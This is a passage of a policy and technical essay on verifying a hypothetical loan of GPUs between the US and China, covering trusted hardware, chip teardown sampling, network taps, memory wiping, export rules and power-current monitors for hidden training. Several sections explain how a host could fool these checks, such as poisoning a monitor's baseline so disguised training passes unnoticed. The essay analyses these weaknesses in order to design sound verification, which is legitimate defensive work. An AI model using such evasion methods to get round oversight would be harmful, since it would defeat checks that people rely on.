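The hardest remaining problem was authentication, which means showing that the device does what both sides agreed and nothing else. The UK government requires both the host and the inspectors to approve any equipment as "incapable of acquiring sensitive information" and restricted to its agreed tasks. But once a device has measured a real warhead, the host has good reason not to let the inspectors take the device away for examination.

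The Trilateral Initiative considered two solutions. The IAEA could build the devices and let the two countries review them, but a review might take up to 18 months. Alternatively, the countries could build many copies, and the IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest for use. The experts preferred the second method, but the project ended before they had settled the question or decided what should happen if an object failed the test.

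A trustworthy device can still give a misleading result if the host controls its surroundings. In a 2010 exercise, Norwegians played the inspectors at a British nuclear weapons site. For security reasons, the hosts wouldn't provide building plans or explain how they made the containers. The inspectors couldn't rule out the hosts fooling the detector, so they never settled on a suitable inspection plan. A GPU borrower might similarly install a perfect monitoring device on one cable and send its training traffic through another.

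The analogy with GPUs is limited because a GPU server gives a hidden function far more chances to leak data. An information barrier can work slowly, disconnected from any network, and only needs to report pass or fail, while a GPU server has to serve customers all day and send out long answers.

### Publishing the design

The countries could publish the designs of the parts that enforce the agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest letting other countries, companies and independent researchers examine them, with large cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. Even the US and China might miss something that a wider search would find.

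A rival government that finds a flaw might keep it secret for later use. Harack and colleagues suggest paying only the first person to report each flaw, which gives honest researchers a reason to hurry. The countries should also publish the design well before they build the hardware. This partly addresses the lender's fear, because the lender would have time to repair weaknesses before the borrower has any machines to attack.

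Publishing the design doesn't show that the delivered chips match it. The factory could add a few circuits, and the chips would still pass every ordinary test.

### Taking chips apart

To compare a chip with its design, a laboratory can photograph the top layer with a scanning microscope, strip it off and photograph the next. This destroys the chip, and Harack and colleagues are unsure whether the method would work on the most advanced ones. They know of no way to image such a chip without destroying it, because it has tens of billions of transistors and dozens of layers. It is also impossible to prove that two chips are identical, so even if one matches its design, the others may not.

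Random selection partly makes up for this. Suppose the lender has altered *m* of the 10,000 GPUs, and after delivery the borrower picks *n* at random to take apart. The chance that the first one is unaltered is (10,000 − *m*)/10,000. If it is, the chance for the next is (9,999 − *m*)/9,999, and so on. The chance of finding at least one altered GPU is therefore

1 − (10,000 − *m*)/10,000 × (9,999 − *m*)/9,999 × …,

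with *n* fractions in the product. If *m* and *n* are both 100, the fractions run from 9,900/10,000 to 9,801/9,901. Their product is 0.36, so the borrower has a 64 percent chance of finding an altered GPU.

| Altered GPUs | Chance of finding one by destroying 100 | GPUs to destroy for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 9.6% | About 2,590 |
| 100 | 64% | 294 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 29 |

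Random inspection works well against a hidden switch, because the lender would need to alter perhaps half of the GPUs to make the loan useless, and taking five apart would give the borrower a 97 percent chance of finding an altered one. Like seals, it works badly against theft of the weights. Harack and colleagues also consider random inspection hopeless if one modified device is enough to break into the system.

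These figures assume that the laboratory always recognises an alteration. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of detection in the worked example would fall from 64 to about 39 percent. If the back door is part of the original design, all 10,000 GPUs have it, so comparing them with one another would not reveal it, and finding it would require understanding what the circuits do.

The borrower has to choose which GPUs it takes away, or at least share in a random draw, so that the lender can't steer the selection towards clean units. The lender should also revoke the attestation key of every GPU the borrower takes, in case the borrower extracts the key.

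### Simpler chips and shared factories

Inspection is easier if the trusted part is an older, simpler chip. Harack and colleagues report that laboratories can reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features. These chips are far too slow to run a modern AI model, but they could guard the connections of a GPU server that neither side fully trusts.

A chip guarding a server's outside connection may not need to be fast. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's upper estimate, eight GPUs running DeepSeek-R1 produce 80,000 tokens per second, which is 160 kilobytes per second at two bytes per token, plus the incoming prompts. A processor from the 1990s could hash that much data. Loading the model through the same chip at two megabytes per second would take nearly four days, but the borrower would rarely need to do it. The slow link would also hinder large training runs across several servers. However,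 the chip couldn't detect what happened inside each server or prevent a hidden timer from disabling the GPUs.

The two countries could also build the hardware together, with engineers from both sides watching each step from design to installation. American and Soviet teams developed nuclear verification tools together during the Cold War. Harack and colleagues think joint production would allow much faster trusted chips, but only if someone invents a way to watch a leading factory without learning its trade secrets.

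American policy is moving in the opposite direction. The defence bill would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment, so a shared factory for the most advanced chips seems very unlikely. A simple guard chip from an older production line would reveal much less, so it is a more realistic joint project. Shih and colleagues, whose team includes American and Chinese researchers, also discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both trust.

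### Two boxes in series

Each country could instead build its own box and connect the two one after the other. Harack and colleagues raise a version of this idea as a question for future research. In the loan, it could work as follows if the borrower hosts the machines:

1. Every message leaving a server passes through the lender's box and then through the borrower's.
2. Each box hashes the message together with a random number that the borrower supplies.
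3. The lender's box signs its hash, using a method that allows only one valid signature for each hash.
4. The borrower's box checks that the two hashes match and that the signature is valid. It then sends the signed hash to the lender and keeps the message for any later inspection.

The lender trusts the record because its own box signed it. The borrower doesn't have to trust the lender's box, because the borrower's box blocks everything except the one correct hash and signature. Allowing only one signature also prevents the lender's box from hiding data in the random number that an ordinary signature uses.

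The lender's box could still leak small amounts of information by delaying messages, failing at chosen moments, or emitting radio signals. The borrower can counter the delays by releasing messages at fixed times, and can block the radio signals by putting the box in a metal enclosure. If both boxes contain parts from the same supplier, a single back door could also affect both.

A mismatch doesn't show which box is at fault. Harack and colleagues suggest adding a third box from a country that both sides consider credible, which would also alert everyone to a mismatch. If two hashes agree and one differs, the box that produced the different hash is probably at fault, provided that no two of the countries are working together.

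Either box can also stop all traffic, so the lender's box could act as an off switch. This is less dangerous to the borrower than a switch inside the GPUs, because the borrower can disconnect the box in an emergency and keep the machines running. The lender would notice that its signed records had stopped, but it could no longer control the GPUs.

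## Where the machines stand and who watches them

If a secure device fails, the damage depends on where the machines are and how else they are monitored. A lender that discovers misuse at its own site can cut the power within minutes, but a borrower whose weights have leaked can't undo the leak. Several proposals therefore combine guards, instruments and informants so that the loan's security doesn't depend on any one device.

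### What a broken box would cost

Misuse of the GPUs does more damage the longer it lasts. At 400 trillion operations per second each, 10,000 GPUs perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations in a day. If the lender hosts the machines and stops a forbidden training run after one day, the borrower gets at most that much computation from the run. If the borrower hosts them and evades the limits, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in four years, nearly 1,500 times as many.

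The table compares what each side could lose in each layout.

| Where the machines are | If secrecy fails | If the limits on use fail | What the injured side can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender's site | The borrower loses its weights and prompts for good | The borrower trains until the lender notices | The lender cuts the power; the borrower stops sending data |
| Borrower's site, borrower's model | The lender learns something only if data gets out through the borrower's network | The borrower has unrestricted GPUs for as long as they work | The lender refuses spare parts and further shipments |
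| Borrower's site, lender's model | The lender loses its weights for good | Same | Same |
| Joint site | Either side can lose its secrets, but the thief also has to get past the other side's guards | The borrower trains until the lender's guards or instruments notice | Either side stops the machines, if the agreement allows it |

Both sides can reduce these losses in advance. The borrower could run a model whose weights are already public, such as DeepSeek-R1, so that only its prompts would be at risk. It could also keep its ministries' questions on machines at home. A lender that ships GPUs could send 1,000 at a time, and send each new batch only after its inspectors have checked the previous one.

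### What guards add at a joint site

Guards stop some attacks much better than others. TEE.fail requires someone to attach a device to a server's memory, which is hard to do in front of another country's guards. BadFuse requires only control of the server's software, so an administrator could carry it out from a keyboard despite the guards. The two countries would therefore have to agree on who administers the servers and jointly approve changes to the software.

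Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite, because seals and similar methods are unlikely to give full protection against a capable state in the near future. Guards, cameras or sensors would continuously watch:

- the perimeter of the site
- who enters, and which devices they touch
- the cables of the monitoring equipment
- any unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers.

The radio and sound sensors would send the other country only alarms. Inspectors would also check random samples of seals and simple analog parts, and confirm who made each device. They wouldn't need to look inside advanced chips.

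### American rules on remote use and shipment

The United States has recently made remote lending harder. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are based in China or have an ultimate parent company there (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, says it aims to stop companies from avoiding limits on chip shipments by using chips remotely in third countries.

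The rule applies above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H200, the successor to the H100, performs nearly 2,000 trillion eight-bit operations per second at its peak, so its TPP is about 15,800. About 760 H200s would reach the threshold, and 10,000 would have about 13 times that amount. Splitting the loan between sites might not avoid the rule, because it counts data centres together if their networks let them work as a unit.

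Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Tencent's deal in Japan for 15,000 B200s is about 45 times the threshold. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned users. This licence requirement complicates any plan to use one of these countries as a neutral host.

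The rule covers chips exported or transferred abroad, so it doesn't seem to cover a data centre in the United States whose chips never left the country. The licence for remote access in the proposed defence bill might cover such a data centre.

Shipping older chips to China became easier in January 2026. BIS now reviews applications case by case, rather than presuming it will refuse them, for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a certain memory speed. This includes the H200 but not the B200. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* lists some of the conditions. The total computing power of the exported chips can't exceed half of that shipped to American customers. The chips can't go to restricted military users. The applicant also has to describe how the recipient screens remote users, and name the intended remote users in China and certain other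 countries.

According to the Federal Register (2026), the presumption of refusal still applies if a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre outside China. This works against a lender that wants to keep control, because chips in a friendly third country would usually be easier to inspect or recover than chips in China. None of these rules bans a loan outright, and a US government that wanted to lend could approve the licences itself.

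### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the two countries set up a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the term both presidents agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence". They also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, but *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A jointly guarded data centre might be hard to reconcile with that position.

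In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would involve sharing testing methods and creating a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would help a lender that has to approve a model it can't see.

The presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new export rule took effect. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI security risks and for keeping AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But *Trump, Xi signal closeness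 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the disputes over AI chips and export controls as unresolved. The governments are discussing warnings and principles, but they are still far from letting each other's inspectors into a data centre.

### Six layers of checking

If the governments agreed to inspections, they could combine several methods that fail in different ways. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on existing research and 18 interviews with experts to propose six layers of checks on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Each layer, if complete, is meant to be enough to verify compliance by itself. The table applies the layers to the loan.

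| Layer | What it could catch if others fail | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | The wrong model or program, even if traffic and power use look normal | The borrower or lender has to trust the supplier, and researchers have broken similar features |
| Taps on the cables between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work, even if a chip's attestation is forged | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
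| Sensors for power and similar signals | Work on a machine whose cables nobody has tapped, since it still draws current | Power use gives little information about what a computation is for |
| Protected whistleblowers | Tampering, or a secret site that has no instruments | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between accounts, even if nobody volunteers information | Some people lie well |
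| National intelligence services | Secret sites, without any help from the host | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

Suppose each of three layers has a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. If they fail independently, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one detects it (1 − 0.5³). But the extra layers add almost no protection if one bribed technician can disable all three.

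Some of the proposed layers share a weak point. Taps and power sensors both produce data that someone must analyse confidentially, and Baker and colleagues expect this to require small trusted clusters of computers. If both layers used the same cluster, an attacker who broke into it could defeat both. The countries could give each layer its own cluster, but this would cost more and leave more equipment to guard.

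The staff-based layers could start soonest because they need no new technology. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research advances substantially. They also warn about checks that double as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

### Designs for untrusted hardware

Harack and colleagues start from pessimistic assumptions about how hard verification will be, and outline two approaches to confidential computing that both sides could verify. A cautious design, such as one built around simple guard chips, depends on fewer things going well but needs more equipment and slower connections. Harack's later article *AI Verification* (2026) suggests that new tools could make AI agreements credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

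Cankaya wants a system that the parties could add to existing data centres within weeks or months. It would use parts already on sale and cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. It relies on network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. If the borrower hosts the machines, it would work as follows:

1. Several simple taps, made by different suppliers, copy and hash the same traffic. The system compares their hashes.
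2. The lender receives the signed hashes. The traffic itself never leaves the site, even in encrypted form.
3. The borrower stores the original traffic. At full output, the 10,000 GPUs would produce about 17 terabytes of answers a day, so three months of answers would take up about 1.6 petabytes.
4. The lender later picks random entries for replay in the secure evaluation environment.

A borrower that disabled a tap would leave a gap in the hashes. To avoid detection, it would have to make the taps produce plausible false records that passed later replays. A lender that rigged a tap would have trouble getting data out, because the borrower receives a copy of everything the tap sends and can recalculate the hashes.

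Either side could practise its attack in secret on a copy of the equipment. The attack would still have to defeat every layer at once, every time it was used, because a single failure could expose the cheater. Cankaya acknowledges that the threat model needs more work from security experts.

False alarms are a political problem as well as a technical one. A mismatched hash could mean cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped one bit. The agreement will quickly collapse if the countries treat every mismatch as cheating, but cheaters will claim malfunction if that excuse is accepted. Cankaya proposes first testing the system for typical errors, then agreeing on a series of steps in which the countries disclose more and more until they reach a finding of either error or malice.

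*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes taps on the connection between a data centre and the outside world. They would have to handle millions of packets per second without giving the verifier a way to extract secrets. Taps on the cables between GPUs could also capture some of the computation, which would help if someone bypassed the outer taps.

### Plan A and limits on network traffic

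The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, countries agree to slow AI development and monitor data centres. AI data centres usually have a backend network, which carries gradients between racks of GPUs during training, and a frontend network, which carries prompts and answers. Plan A would remove the backend network and limit traffic on the frontend.

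If each rack were limited to sending 10 megabytes per second, that would probably be enough for text. At that rate, one set of gradients for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. Ordinary training exchanges gradients every few seconds, so the limit would practically stop it.

Newer training methods compress these corrections and send them less often. A trillion-weight model using the same compression and timing as Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion weights, would need about 46 minutes of communication for every five minutes of calculation. Training would be about ten times slower, if the method worked at that size. Covenant-72B used only 20 copies of the model, while a large data centre might need thousands.

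Traffic limits may be less effective against reinforcement learning, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective. Limits designed for text would also restrict legitimate work with video. At 5 megabits per second each, 16 video streams would use up a rack's allowance.

Lucid Computing would also divide the GPUs into small groups with limited outside traffic, but would send each customer request to a randomly chosen group. Random routing makes it harder to spread one training run across several groups. Nobody has to read or replay the traffic, so the borrower reveals less.

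### Wiping the memory

Plan A would also wipe each rack's memory from time to time. The verifier fills the memory with random data, then asks for it back. The rack can return all of the data only if its memory holds almost nothing else. The operator then reloads an approved model.

Wiping the memory adds protection if some training gets past the traffic limit. Each wipe erases the training progress stored on a rack, and the rack can recover only what fits through the slow connection. At 10 megabytes per second, a rack wiped daily could recover at most 864 gigabytes between wipes.

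Amodo's first test took about 24 hours to wipe a rack and apparently left more than 100 terabytes of storage untouched. Removing the rack's storage drives would shorten the process, and the operator could then keep approved weights on a separate server nearby.

### How little data an inference needs

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* claims that someone with a fixed copy of the model and its software can reproduce an inference from a small input and limited computing, while large-scale training needs vastly more. The paper calls this property of inference "compartmentalization", and the idea that traffic and replay can separate inference from training depends on it.

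A workload is compartmentalized if it divides into pieces that can each be reproduced separately in this way. A million-token prompt takes up about two megabytes, at two bytes per token. Reproducing the final model from a training run on a trillion tokens takes a million times as much input.

A borrower couldn't cheat by dividing training into small steps, each with no more tokens than an ordinary prompt. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, which aren't in the fixed copy. For a model with a trillion weights, the current weights and the running averages used in training take up at least 10 terabytes, about five million times as much as the long prompt. The borrower would have to supply this data for the replay or repeat the whole run from the beginning, and either would exceed the limits.

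The paper argues that a data centre can't pass its checks while doing a frontier training run, even with algorithms designed to fool them. The checks are also meant to avoid revealing confidential information. Like proofs and replays, they wouldn't stop a borrower from training on the answers elsewhere.

Other work supports the inference part of the claim. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) found that Nvidia GPUs can reproduce outputs exactly, without slowing the service, if the operator records details such as the exact weights and the number of requests processed together. This doesn't work for software that uses one class of operations whose order can vary. The paper estimates that checking enough samples would need only tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, however large the service is.

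### If the agreement breaks down

Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, lists unsolved problems in *Plan A* (2026), including secret AI projects and the theft of weights. One criticism of the scenario is that it leaves large numbers of chips in place and only restricts their use. If the agreement collapsed, the owners could quickly use the chips for AI research. Larsen suggests studying a version that limits computing power itself.

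The same criticism applies to a loan of shipped GPUs, because the seals and sensors may work perfectly until the borrower withdraws from the agreement and expels the inspectors. At a joint site, the outcome of a withdrawal would depend on which country the site was in and how fast the other side could disable the machines.

Larsen currently estimates that cutting the computing available for AI research by a factor of ten would make a rapid acceleration in AI about six times slower, with a plausible range of 3.5 to 8. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving.

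### Detecting hidden training from electric current

A power sensor could provide evidence of training without reading any of the borrower's data. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 GPU to record 17 AI models during training and inference, and 25 other workloads. Software can learn to recognise training from such labelled examples, but it may miss training that looks different from them.

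In November, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different approach on the same type of GPU. The software learned only what the current looks like during permitted work (reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle) and raised an alarm when the current looked different. It therefore needed no examples of cheating.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current and divided the recording into five-second windows. The software scored each window by how unusual it was. The threshold was the score that only 5 percent of windows exceeded in a separate recording of permitted work. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows containing prohibited training, including training Kimpson had tried to disguise.

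For continuous monitoring, the software started a new window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for nearly all of that time and spent only about 28 minutes generating answers. The monitor raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes, but the period was so short that the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6.3 per hour.

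### When the recording is wrong

The method depends heavily on the recording of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the GPU's idle time. False alarms at that rate make the monitor useless, but the inspectors would notice the problem.

A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work. Suppose permitted work scores at most 0.60, and the inspectors set the threshold at the score that five out of 100 windows exceed. If the borrower secretly trains during six of those windows, and each scores about 0.70, the threshold rises to about 0.70 and similar training passes unnoticed. In the experiment, training in about 5 percent of the windows used to set the threshold was enough to hide one type of disguised training completely.

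An honest mistake had a similar effect. When Kimpson included idle time in the recording used to set the threshold but not in the one used to train the software, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms during permitted work.

Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording and make sure that the borrower couldn't train during it. They would also need recordings from several days, because software that had learned from one short session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of work on other days. They should also regularly run training themselves to check that the monitor detects it. These tests should include disguised training, because the corrupted monitor missed it while still catching obvious training.

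### From one GPU to 10,000

Kimpson used one GPU and a model with 168 million weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has about 4,000 times as many. A real service splits a large model across several GPUs, and its load changes with customer demand. The inspectors would need a recording of every kind of permitted work, and Kimpson didn't test how quickly the set of recordings would grow. Kimpson also didn't test the detector against an operator who studied it and then adjusted the disguise, as a state certainly would.

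False alarms would be a serious problem at this scale. One alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours means more than 1,100 alarms per hour across 10,000 GPUs. Even if the rate were a thousand times lower, inspectors would have to investigate about 27 alarms a day. An alarm shows only that the work looked different from the declaration, so harmless undeclared computing would also set it off. Using one sensor for a whole rack would mean fewer alarms, but a single GPU used to cheat would contribute only a small part of the signal. Kimpson didn't test one sensor on several GPUs.

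The lender could instead look for many alarms at the same time, because large training runs use many GPUs together. At 1,100 false alarms per hour, about three would occur in any ten seconds if they were independent, while a training run on 1,000 GPUs might set off hundreds. But a software update that reached every server at once could look similar, so inspectors would still have to find out what caused the alarms.

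## Whether a box would survive a state's attempt to break it

The case against relying on a box has five premises:

1. The host has the machine to itself for as long as it likes.
2. A state can spend far more than the academics who have broken enclaves.
3. An attack that works once may work on every device of the same design.
4. Nobody can recall stolen weights.
5. Nobody has tested a box against a state's best effort.

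Sceptics conclude that no box would survive. Their premises are mostly true of hardware on sale today, so a state could probably open a device eventually. Whether that would ruin the loan depends mainly on how many devices the state would have to open and whether anyone would notice.

### Time alone with the machine

Cankaya doubts that technology alone can protect a machine from a host with great resources, and considers full assurance against tampering "unlikely to be solved in the near future (if ever)", at least while defenders don't know everything the attacker can do. *AViD Workshop 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about attestation, the reports that hardware produces about itself. If a rival controls the data centre, these reports are "likely to be insufficient on their own".

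The host can practise for years on copies of the device, but it can attack the machines that hold the secrets only once they arrive, and perhaps only between inspections. If the two countries used a device made only for the loan, the host would have to build its own replicas to practise on or use up lent units, which inspectors could count.

A slow attack also gains the borrower less. If the GPUs lasted four years and the borrower needed two to defeat their limits, it would get only half as much unrestricted computing as it would by defeating them immediately. Delay protects a secret, however, only if the secret loses its value in the meantime.

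Some limits on a chip's use would hold however long the host had it. Gloria Z, in an essay on enclaves that MIRI published in June 2026, mentions chips with one model's weights fixed permanently in the metal. Such a chip has no key to steal or setting to change, so the borrower couldn't use it for training. Gloria Z considers the idea too rigid for the industry because developers release new models so often. It would also do little to keep the weights secret, since a laboratory might be able to read them by photographing the chip's layers.

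### A state's budget

Scher and Thiergart warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024) that existing AI chips may not be "sufficiently secure against well-resourced nation-state actors". Petrie and Aarne took a similar view of the best sealed enclosures in April 2025.

The cheap academic attacks support this view for server enclaves, but the evidence is thinner for the top-rated security modules. A state could spend thousands of times as much as a university on attacking these modules, but no published figure shows how much a successful attack would cost.

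Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, agree with the sceptics that attackers have many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that isn't grounded in hardware. But they draw the opposite conclusion and want to add protective mechanisms to AI chips.

A large budget also pays for attacks that bypass the box. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the interviewer Rodriguez that security experts at leading AI companies say of the Chinese government, "if they really wanted something, they could take it." *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* (Harjas, 2026) describes a recent example, in which the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employees' accounts.

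These remarks concern companies' own networks rather than sealed hardware, but they affect how strong a box has to be. If a rival can steal a model from its developer for $5 million, it has little reason to spend $50 million breaking into a box to get it. This argument applies only to secrecy, and it will weaken if AI companies improve their security. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

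### From one device to thousands

An attacker who breaks one device may gain a method of attack, a key or both. Manufacturers can limit the value of a stolen key by giving every device a different one. The attacker then has to repeat the physical work of extracting the key on each device, even after perfecting the method.

Giving each device a different key is a good way to protect limits on use, because the borrower gains little until it has freed many GPUs from those limits. It does much less to keep the model secret, because every server in the loan holds the same weights, and a thief needs to open only one to steal them. The owner could split the model so that each server held an eighth of it, but the thief would still need to open only eight servers.

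Attestation is also vulnerable to a single stolen key, at least until someone notices the theft and revokes the key.

A mathematical break would be worse than a physical one, because the attacker would spend almost nothing per device. Different keys and armed guards would not help. Such breaks are uncommon. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptography researcher Edoardo Persichetti calling the NSA's December warning "quite rare". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

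### How long a stolen model matters

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes leading models' weights as the product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and labour, and as easy for a thief to use. It also describes them as unusually defensible because the files are so large. Size helps when the thief has to send the weights through a monitored network, but much less when the thief has already opened the machine, since copying a terabyte at one gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes.

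A leak matters less if the model soon becomes outdated. Helen Toner, an expert on AI policy and China, told Wiblin around the time of OpenAI's o3 model that the American lead over China was about nine months, or possibly longer. If that were still the gap, a Chinese host that took two years to extract an American model would probably have built something better by then.

This reply covers the secrecy of weights but not of prompts, and unrestricted GPUs remain useful whichever model they run. The delay may also happen only once, because a host that has developed an attack can use it on the next model as soon as that model arrives, unless the hardware has changed too.

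Faster progress in AI would make old models obsolete sooner, but it could also make one stolen model far more valuable. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, November 27, 2026), Kokotajlo and the Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil disagreed about the chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it at more than 50 percent and Erdil at around 20 percent.

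A thief who stole a model able to do AI research could use it to build the next one. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, fears that China could steal a superintelligent model partway through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research, and that American companies could then no longer risk slowing down. Christiano wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their weights and research secrets. A lender with similar fears could run an older model on the lent machines and keep its best one at home.

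### When detection is enough

Some researchers are much more hopeful about verification. Harack and colleagues concluded in July 2025 that countries could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres "within a few years if serious efforts are made". *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) gives one to two years for developing verification that doesn't require the countries to trust each other. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements are probably verifiable even at short notice, given strong political will.

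These forecasts don't assume that a chip can withstand a state's attack on its own. One scheme by Harack and colleagues combines special-purpose hardware with a data centre that both countries have verified. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls mutually trusted computing "a tall order" and relies on inspectors' access to make up for missing technology. The hopeful researchers and the sceptics therefore disagree less than they seem to. Cankaya, for instance, doubts tamper-proofing but still proposes a complete verification system.

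Detecting tampering can be enough even when preventing it fails, because an attacker who wants to stay hidden has to avoid detection every time. Participants in the AViD workshop thought tamper detection and several layers of defence could make tampering harder for such an attacker. One of them, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, presented methods that look for signs of tampering in the hardware's physical properties.

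Detecting tampering quickly is most useful for enforcing limits on how the machines are used, especially while the lender can still switch them off. Detection can't recover leaked secrets, but the threat of it may deter theft, unless the attacker no longer cares about being caught.

### The cost of an attack

An attack has a fixed cost *F* for developing the method and a further cost *c* for each device. An attacker who opens *n* devices and obtains a total value *V* gains, before any penalty,

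*G* = *V* − *F* − *cn*.

The attacker holds back if *p* × *C*, the chance of detection times the loss from getting caught, is greater than *G*. Nobody has published a value for *F* for a state attacking a sealed GPU, so the figures here are assumptions that show which quantities matter.

Suppose the borrower hosts the 10,000 GPUs, and each would be worth an extra $40,000 to it without the limits. Developing the attack costs $50 million, and applying it costs $5,000 per GPU. Removing the limits from all 10,000 is therefore worth $400 million and costs $100 million, for a net gain of $300 million.

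The borrower needs to free about 1,430 GPUs just to recover its development costs. If it opens that many, inspectors who check 30 randomly chosen seals have a 99 percent chance of finding an opened GPU, assuming they always recognise the damage. If they recognise it only one time in ten, the chance is 35 percent.

Stealing weights requires only one successful break. Suppose the weights are worth $500 million, consistent with IAPS's description, and the thief ruins $1 million worth of machines. The table starts from these figures and changes one or two assumptions at a time. The GPU figures are based on inspectors checking 30 seals and recognising all damage.

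| Target | Changed assumption | Gain before penalty | Chance of detection | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 GPUs | None | $300 million | Nearly 100% | $300 million |
| 10,000 GPUs | Each costs $45,000 to open | −$100 million | Nearly 100% | None |
| 10,000 GPUs | Three in four destroy themselves | $0 | Nearly 100% | None |
| 1,000 GPUs | None | −$15 million | 96% | None |
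| 1,000 GPUs | The attack already exists | $35 million | 96% | $37 million |
| Weights | None | $449 million | 50% | $898 million |
| Weights | A more careful thief | $449 million | 5% | $9 billion |
| Weights | Ten times as many ruined machines | $440 million | 50% | $880 million |
| Weights | Developing the attack costs $500 million | −$1 million | 50% | None |
| Weights | Theft takes a year, and the value halves every six months | $74 million | 50% | $148 million |
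| Weights | The thief values them at $10 billion | $9.95 billion | 50% | $19.9 billion |

The cost of breaking each device matters most for limits on use. If opening a GPU costs more than an unrestricted GPU is worth, the attack loses money however cheap it was to develop. Chips that destroy themselves have a similar effect, because the borrower pays for each attempt and ends up with fewer working GPUs.

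For secrecy, the added cost of attacking each device hardly matters. The owner needs either a box that costs about as much to break as the model is worth or a realistic chance of catching the thief. If the lender hosts the machines in its own building, the chance of detection may be too low for any plausible penalty to deter theft. Guards at a joint site would raise that chance. Developing an attack on today's server enclaves also costs far less than the assumed $50 million.

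Server enclaves also protect banks and cloud customers, so a state's intelligence agency may already have developed an attack on the same product before the loan begins, leaving it no fixed cost to pay. A device made specially for the loan would force the agency to develop a new attack.

Money only roughly measures what a government wants, and a country that can't buy enough chips at any price may value a freed GPU at much more than $40,000. At $100,000 each, the borrower would gain $900 million from freeing all 10,000 and would break even after about 530. To deter the borrower from freeing them openly, the lender has to threaten something the borrower will still care about after the agreement ends, such as wider trade.

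### Attacking a box before relying on it

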